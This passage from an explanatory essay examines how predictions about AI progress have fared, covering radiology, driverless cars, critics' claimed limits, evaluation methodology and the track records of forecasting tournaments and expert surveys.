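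Part of the reason is institutional. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Hall (2026) reported in June that regulators had given a special designation to software that drafts chest X-ray reports, but a radiologist still has to approve each one.

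Success in a test does not guarantee success in a clinic. In the 1990s, early programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms improved doctors' accuracy in trials. Mousa writes that when seven American clinics adopted them, doctors there performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

### Cars without drivers

Promises about self-driving cars came with unusually clear dates, and Mitchell collected several that named 2020. In 2015 The Guardian told readers that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2019 that his company would have more than a million cars with full self-driving within a year. None of these predictions came true. Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving but told California's regulators that the feature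 could not drive autonomously.

Driverless taxis did arrive, but on a much smaller scale than forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the end of 2025, it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities, with a few thousand cars. General Motors had by then stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to travel in some cities, but most car owners still drive themselves.

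The general claim that cars would drive themselves therefore came true late, while the forecasts of millions of self-driving cars by 2020 were wrong. The difference hardly mattered to a company that had planned its factories around 2020, but it is important for judging whether the technology can work at all. A sceptic who took the missed deadlines as proof that it couldn't would also have been wrong.

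Demonstrations made self-driving look easier than it was. If a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, a journalist on a test drive will almost certainly see none. But a million such cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would make a million a year. Most of the work is in handling rare situations that a demonstration is unlikely to include.

### Why AI looks easier than it is

Mitchell blames such errors on four common assumptions, one of which is that any success is a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", borrowing the term from Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Deep Blue is an example, since its methods led to little outside chess. But Mitchell also cites a description of GPT-3 as a "step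 toward general intelligence", and GPT-3's successors can write software, translate and prove theorems. The fallacy is a reason not to assume that a success will lead to further progress, but it doesn't help predict which successes will.

Names can also mislead. In 1976 McDermott complained that programmers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood, which is good advice whether progress is fast or slow. Mitchell applies the same criticism to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", which test only a limited version of the skill and may reward shortcuts.

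Third, she disputes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends heavily on the body and the emotions, and doubts that anything like pure reason can exist apart from them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the strongest version of her view, because the model that helped find it had no body. It leaves open whether a machine without a body could have the full range of human abilities.

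The remaining assumption is that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to a billion years of evolution of the senses and movement, which lets people do these things without noticing how hard they are. Driving fits the pattern well, and so do Simon's 1960 guesses that people would keep work such as rough manual jobs and operating earth-moving equipment.

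Conversation doesn't fit Moravec's paradox well, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. Conversation feels effortless to people, as walking does, but they have also left an enormous written record of it that a language model can learn from.

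## What the cases share and where they differ

Bar-Hillel's conclusion about machine translation held for about sixty years, while evidence against Apple's suggestion about reasoning models appeared within five months. The table lists these two predictions and five others by date.

| Prediction | Reason given | What removed the obstacle | Years until reversal | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
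| High-quality automatic translation is unattainable (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Machines cannot have the necessary knowledge of the world | A new design, and training on vast amounts of text | About 60, for widely written languages | Hand-written rules were not enough |
| Networks with more trained layers are probably "sterile" (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Single-layer machines have provable limits, and early experiments scaled badly | A new training method, then data and computing power | 17 to backpropagation, 43 to the ImageNet contest | The theorems about single-layer machines |
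| A machine may need a century to win at Go (Hut, 1997) | Search was too slow, and nobody could program judgement of a position | Neural networks that learned from games | 19 | Brute-force search was not enough |
| Deep learning cannot meaningfully approach the ARC puzzles (Chollet, 2019) | Skill gained by practice does not carry over to new puzzles | Training in reasoning, and many attempts per puzzle | 5 | Scaling up the models of 2019 to 2023 did not work |
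| It is time to consider approaches other than GPT-2's (Marcus, 2020) | GPT-2 could not count or keep track of objects | Size, and training to follow instructions | About 2 | The description of GPT-2 |
| Size alone would take 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent on MATH (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) | A much larger model scored only slightly higher | Mathematical text, worked examples and majority votes | 1¼ for the score, never for the claim about size | Size alone was unaffordable |
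| Reasoning models may face fundamental barriers (Apple, 2025) | They collapsed on taller Towers of Hanoi | Software that asked for one move at a time and took votes | Under 1 | The models could not do it alone |

Making models larger was not enough by itself to remove any of these obstacles. It came closest in the case of GPT-2, but OpenAI had also trained the later model to follow instructions. Frieder credits a high score in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard in the same contest. The previous year's winner scored 24.03 percent on the private leaderboard, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

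The waits get shorter down the table, partly because later predictions have had less time to fail. Any prediction from 2021 that has already failed must have done so within five years, but others from the same period may stand for decades. The table also leaves out predictions that have not failed, such as Dreyfus's claim that hand-written rules would not produce common sense.

In every case, the critics described the systems of their day fairly accurately. Any mistakes they made were in inferring from those systems what later ones would do.

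### From one failure to a limit

The simplest mistake is to treat the result of one prompt or test setup as a measure of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup and 100 percent with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8 to 97.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard setup with 81.2 percent, so the setup also affects which model looks best.

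According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings as fair if any customer can use them, the developer did not design them for the test, and the settings and the cost are public. Under this rule, a score measures a model together with the software around it.

Researchers also test an old or small model and draw conclusions about the whole method. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the models in papers and the best ones available was growing by about four points a year on their index. Some gap is unavoidable because research takes time, but researchers also test cheap versions of models when stronger ones are already on sale. Only 21.2 percent of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on.

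The losses from such choices can compound. If nine choices about the model and its settings each reduce performance by 5 percent, 63 percent of the best possible performance remains (0.95^9). If each reduces it by 10 percent, only 39 percent remains. Gringras and Salahshoor use this as an illustration and warn that real choices interact, so the losses do not simply multiply.

Even a study of the best model with the best settings tests only the current method. The trend that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on MATH stopped being a useful guide once Google changed the training text and the prompt. Predictions about "language models" are also ambiguous because the term now covers more kinds of system. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, while today's language models are also trained with rewards for correct answers. A critic who says that language models will never do something should specify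 which changes would make a system count as something else. Otherwise the critic can credit any success to a new method while an enthusiast credits it to the old one.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what people know of their language from how well they use it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may do well by cheating, or do badly from nerves despite knowing the subject. Researchers often suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf think they too rarely consider that a model may have failed despite having it.

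A test can require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank studied whether models know that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". They asked models to choose between the two sentences, and separately checked which one the models gave a higher probability. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer lets them see the probabilities.

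A model may also fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. In one puzzle it was given, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Competing processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Some small networks have learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers they memorised earlier still spoil their results until further training removes them.

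The danger is that a model's defenders can excuse any failure this way. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting letters, which the models did badly without running code. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes that a failure shows the lack of an ability only if no other explanation is equally good.

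An alternative explanation should also pass a test. If an extra demand caused the failure, removing it should improve the result. People had beaten language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, asking Gemini for a few moves at a time did not prevent its collapse, which counts against the explanation that the answers were too long.

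Elicitation can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One success is enough if luck and a leaked answer are unlikely explanations, as with a correct proof of an open problem. To show that the ability is absent, a tester would need the model to fail with every reasonable prompt, tool and setting. Suppose a model fails 100 times with one prompt. If it had a 3 percent chance of success each time, 100 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The tester can be fairly sure that the success rate with that prompt is under 3 percent, but has learned little about other prompts.

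In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to show its model cannot do something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that testers can always find some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It suggests that they try about as hard as a motivated criminal would. The company can then claim that the model cannot do the task with a stated amount of help, which is narrower than claiming it cannot do the task at all, but possible to check.

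### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman uses the word "underclaiming" for the habit of describing AI systems as less capable than they are. He thinks it comes partly from a well-meant reaction to hype, and he criticises hype too. Besides the papers that cited old results as if they were current, he looked at a random sample of ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Each paper may have been sound, but someone reading widely would have compared the strengths of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones.

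He also criticises the way researchers use adversarial test sets, which people build by writing questions and keeping those that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, however good it is, and similar models are likely to do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way against them, because people often disagree about the right answers to questions about language. Yet some papers cited low scores on such tests as evidence that language models ignore negation or do not understand language at all.

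Bowman's first worry is about harm AI already does. A researcher who wants a company to stop using a biased system may be tempted to say it does not work. If the company can see that it works, it has little reason to believe the researcher about the bias. His second worry is that people who underestimate current systems will not prepare for stronger ones, which could disrupt education, medicine and law, make mass surveillance more effective or, on some views, cause a catastrophe. He expected such changes over "many years or decades", but ChatGPT came out the year after his paper, so there was less time to prepare than he had supposed.

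Bowman's argument about credibility is plausible, but he offers no evidence that a company has ever ignored a warning for this reason. His examples of misleading citations are much stronger, though he chose most of them himself, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of thousands of abstracts is better evidence that drawing conclusions about "AI" from particular models is normal practice.

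Bowman's main remedy is a rule that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers usually repeat a success with each new model, while few people repeat a failure. He also asked for better benchmarks, for software that lets researchers run an old analysis on a new model, and for more work on forecasting what models will be able to do.

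Few researchers seem to have taken the advice. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the odds of an abstract generalising about AI as a class rose by 23 percent a year between 2022 and 2026. They propose expanding Bowman's rule into a 13-item checklist and want journals and funders to enforce it.

### Does AI need a new paradigm?

Many critics now accept that language models will keep improving but say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a new paradigm, a basic method as different from today's as neural networks were from hand-written rules. Marcus thought in 2022 that a new paradigm was probably necessary. Some critics conclude that AGI must be far away. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the necessary breakthroughs could easily take many decades.

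Scott Alexander replied in May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that the conclusion about timing does not follow even if the critics are right about language models. The transformer was nine years old, and modern deep learning, by his dating, was sixteen. With no other information, he estimates the wait for the next advance of each size from the time since the last one, a rule known as Lindy's law. If t years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within s years is

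s / (t + s)

This estimate assumes that an observer arrives at a random point between two advances, and so is as likely to be in the first half of the wait as in the second. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of another advance as big is one half within nine years and one quarter within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the chance is one quarter within about five years.

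Alexander adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and companies now have the computers for that. He also suspects that they are neglecting alternatives only because scaling still works, and that they would quickly try the proposals they already have if scaling stopped working.

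A sceptic's best answer to Alexander is that the next big advance, whose timing he estimates, might not supply what language models lack, and they may lack several things. Another forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. If each needed its own breakthrough, with an independent one-in-four chance of arriving within three years, the chance of all six arriving in that time would be 1 in 4,096.

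This answer depends heavily on the problems being separate, but one method may help with several at once, as the transformer did with translation, summarization and question answering. The post also goes too far in saying that language models have made no progress on any of the six. ARC-AGI-3 requires planning in unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person. Continual learning is a better example of a gap, because Frieder's agents learned each game by writing down which rules they had confirmed or ruled out, and playing did not change the network's parameters.

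In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander also limits Lindy's law to "conditions of true ignorance" and is unsure what its mathematical assumptions mean for AI. He gives the example of the air speed record, where a good engineer could have estimated the limit of ramjets without needing a rule of thumb. A critic with a comparably detailed account of what AGI requires could reasonably reject his numbers. But *Unsolved research problems* describes the time needed for each problem as hard to predict, and that uncertainty is no reason to expect a long wait rather than a short one.

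Alexander's reply is therefore a good argument against people who think AGI is too distant to worry about. It is much weaker against someone who doubts that AGI will arrive within five years, because by his own estimate a new paradigm is about three times as likely to take longer than that as to arrive sooner.

### When critics may change the test

Critics are accused of moving the goalposts when they drop a test of intelligence because a machine has passed it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts Hofstadter's argument that people do this to keep humanity special. Money can also depend on what counts as AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI announced AGI, a panel of experts would have to verify it.

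But some tests deserve to be dropped. Researchers once expected a program good enough to win at chess to contain ideas useful for many other problems. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that this did not happen. Deep Blue won without being able to do much else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. The Turing test had a similar weakness, since simple chatbots had fooled inexpert judges with conversational tricks long before language models could hold a real conversation. In both cases, there was a reason to distrust the test besides a machine having passed it.

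*Summits and Goalposts* uses an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos as a more general way to tell a fair new test from a moved goalpost. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and Neptune was there. Earlier astronomers had protected the theory that everything circles the Earth by adding more circles after each mismatch, which predicted nothing new. By this standard, a critic may replace a test if the new one comes from a positive account of what is missing and a machine could pass it. A critic who only adds another reason why the latest success does not count is moving the goalposts.

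The ARC puzzles do fairly well by this standard. Chollet published his definition of intelligence before any model came close to solving the puzzles, and each new version tests something specific. His organisation also had a reason to replace the older versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a new kind of overfitting that helped models with the familiar format, though nobody could measure how much.

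A critic can still use a good test unfairly. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called the low score clear evidence that AI had far less than human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence of having it. The second claim is reasonable if it means that passing would not be enough to establish general intelligence, but if failing is evidence against it, passing must be some evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has general intelligence and an even chance that it will pass the test. If a failure would lower that estimate to 5 percent, a pass must raise it to 15 percent, because the two equally likely results must average to the original 10 percent.

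Critics also accuse enthusiasts of making AGI easier to achieve by redefining it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people who say AGI has arrived now define it by benchmark scores or economic value, when the term used to mean flexible competence in new situations. Their complaint about definitions is fair, but they are less convincing when they discount AI's proofs of open problems on the grounds that some problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, stay open because they are obscure. Chen and colleagues take the other side in a comment in Nature. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than they demand of machines.

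*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) proposes testing directly whether a system can do a particular job, which would avoid much of this argument. An employer who wants to replace a translator can check how good the system's translations are without settling what intelligence is.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can invent genuinely new ideas. The earlier versions used tasks that ordinary people found easy, so a machine's failure suggested that it lacked an ability most people have. If most people also fail the new tasks, ARC-AGI-4 may still be a useful test of invention, but a low score will no longer show that a machine lacks ordinary human intelligence.

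## How accurate scored forecasts of AI progress have been

It is much easier to check a forecast that an AI system will score 60 percent on an intelligence test by a certain date than to settle whether the test is fair. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts and published both the accurate and inaccurate ones, so their records can show how often people misjudge AI.

### Steinhardt's contest

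In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predictions of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks. Two tested computer vision. The others were MATH, the competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions from practice exams in many subjects. GPT-3 had scored 44 percent on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 percent.

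The forecasters expected the best scores at the end of June 2022 to be about 13 percent on MATH and 57 percent on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50 and 68 percent. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get more than 20 percent on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even less progress. Their forecast of 52 percent on MATH by 2025 surprised him, because he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50. He thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

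The MATH error looks so large partly because of the deadline. Google published Minerva's score on 29 June, one day before the question closed. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, although Google's paper mentioned an unpublished score of about 20 percent. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the forecast of 13 percent would have been too high. But the forecasters also underestimated the MMLU score, so the timing of one paper doesn't fully explain their errors.

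Hypermind's software may also have made forecasters look more confident than they were. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's review *AI forecasting one year in*, recalled that the software limited how wide a range they could enter. The participant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but was 90 percent sure that the MATH result would still have been above it.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the summer of 2023 and assessed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his forecasts, but two results from one person could easily be luck.

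### What researchers expected

Benchmark scores leave out much of what people want to know, such as when a machine will be able to write a decent essay. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers about a wide range of such milestones.

Planned Obsolescence compared the researchers' 2016 forecasts with what happened and found them reasonably well calibrated overall. However, game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers had expected, while language, including programming, advanced faster. For example, they had expected AI to be able to write code for quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, in about 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

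The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. Grace's group ran that survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers they surveyed expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert when the answers are easy to find online. In Planned Obsolescence's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months.

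The essay milestone is hard to dispute. The comparison with experts is less clear, because models in 2023 often invented facts, and a judge who penalised this heavily might have said they had not yet reached the milestone. Planned Obsolescence also chose these two milestones as examples of surprises, so they show the direction of the error better than its usual size.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

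The largest scored comparison of experts with good general forecasters began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with superforecasters, who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. They worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

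Most of the 172 questions concern 2030 or later. By September 2025, 38 had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the results. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on hard tests, including QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

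| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so it is easy to give it a Brier score. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which makes the outcome 1:

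- The superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95.
- The experts score (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84.
- Someone who had said 50 percent, as if tossing a coin, scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

Lower scores are better, so both groups did far worse than the coin. But a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3 percent chance should happen even if the forecasts are sound. A 2.3 percent forecast scores only 0.0005 when the event doesn't happen. Three such scores would bring the superforecasters' average, including the Olympiad question, down to 0.24, slightly better than the coin.

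All four AI outcomes together are stronger evidence, though not as strong as they look. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. However, they all depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have been wrong on every question. If the least likely outcome could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would be the chance of that outcome, 2.3 percent. The actual chance is somewhere between these two figures, and even 2.3 percent is low enough to suggest that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI.

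Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

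The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own fields.

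The institute also wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, but four months of argument changed few minds. The experts did change their forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030, but in the wrong direction. According to a comment on the Planned Obsolescence article that draws on the tournament's full report, they started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The two groups ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million. The annual State of AI Report (2026) indicates that actual costs have already passed its own forecast of a training run costing more than $1 billion, over five times the higher figure.

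The tournament was also meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold distinctive views about long-run dangers. So far, accuracy on the 38 questions has shown almost no correlation with estimates of the main risks by 2100. The results therefore give no reason to trust either worried or unworried people more on extinction.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

A very different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as mostly junior. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines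 would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Question | Latest figure given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
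| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the record from 2 to 24 percent, and the survey did not include o3's results until several weeks after it opened, so the median combines forecasts from people who started from very different figures. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and some strong models had not been tested.

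Forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise by about 16 points, but they rose by 9. Several had argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, and that companies were working hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and couldn't fully explain why scores rose less than expected. Forecasters underestimated the rise on Cybench. Some thought the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

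The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The outdated figure explains roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which even these enthusiasts had not expected.

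The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance for computer security, 65 percent for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for a forecast of 50 percent on every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

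Survey respondents who expected powerful AI by 2030 did slightly worse than the others, though the difference was too small to mean much. The benchmark results therefore don't show that people who expect powerful AI soon are better forecasters. The survey's task was easier than the tournament's. Its respondents were looking only one year ahead and had already seen what reasoning models could do, while the tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and had to look up to three years ahead.

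### LEAP and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025, surveying a panel of experts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

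In its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by each of three dates. 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The institute also interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, for *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

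| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10 percent or less, and another quarter said 50 percent or more. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative mathematics at all. Others thought it would take an entirely new kind of system. The more optimistic experts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half.

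Less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the number of agents at 10,000. Hassabis's predicted date was therefore about two months too early, and he was wrong about which company would solve the problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

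Even so, the question for 2027 could resolve as "no". Its rules require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but says that mathematicians still have to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* notes that Clay lists both problems as "active". Clay's rules allow it to consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

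AI has probably already met the main condition if the LEAP organisers count Clay's public statements, but it cannot do so before late 2028 if they wait for Clay to complete its own process. Mayland took the strict view, so he gave 2027 a 2 percent chance. His Brier score for that forecast will be 0.0004 if the answer is "no" and 0.96 if it is "yes", compared with 0.01 or 0.81 for the median expert. The proofs are the same in both cases, so these scores will depend mostly on how well each forecaster read the rules.

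The forecasts for 2030 are more informative about mathematics. The median expert gave a solution by 2030 only a 20 percent chance, even though on the strict reading one published by the end of 2028, more than three years after the survey, could count. Mayland suspected that Clay's rules had lowered other people's forecasts, and he may be right, but many forecasters expressed doubts about AI's abilities in their written explanations. An event with a 20 percent chance is not shocking when it happens, but AI settled two of the problems within three months of each other. Someone who gave one solution by 2030 a 20 percent chance would presumably have thought two by the end of 2026 very unlikely.

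The panel was not unusually pessimistic. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 18 people answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. They gave a 27 percent chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of August 2035. The Riemann proof would probably not count, because Levent Alpöge guided the work.

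### The panel's 2026 updates

LEAP's forecasts of AI abilities have also tended to be too low. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so a few lucky answers could change the score a lot.

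METR measures the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still prove accurate, but only if the record rises by just another 20 minutes or so in the more than seven months between that result and the end of the year.

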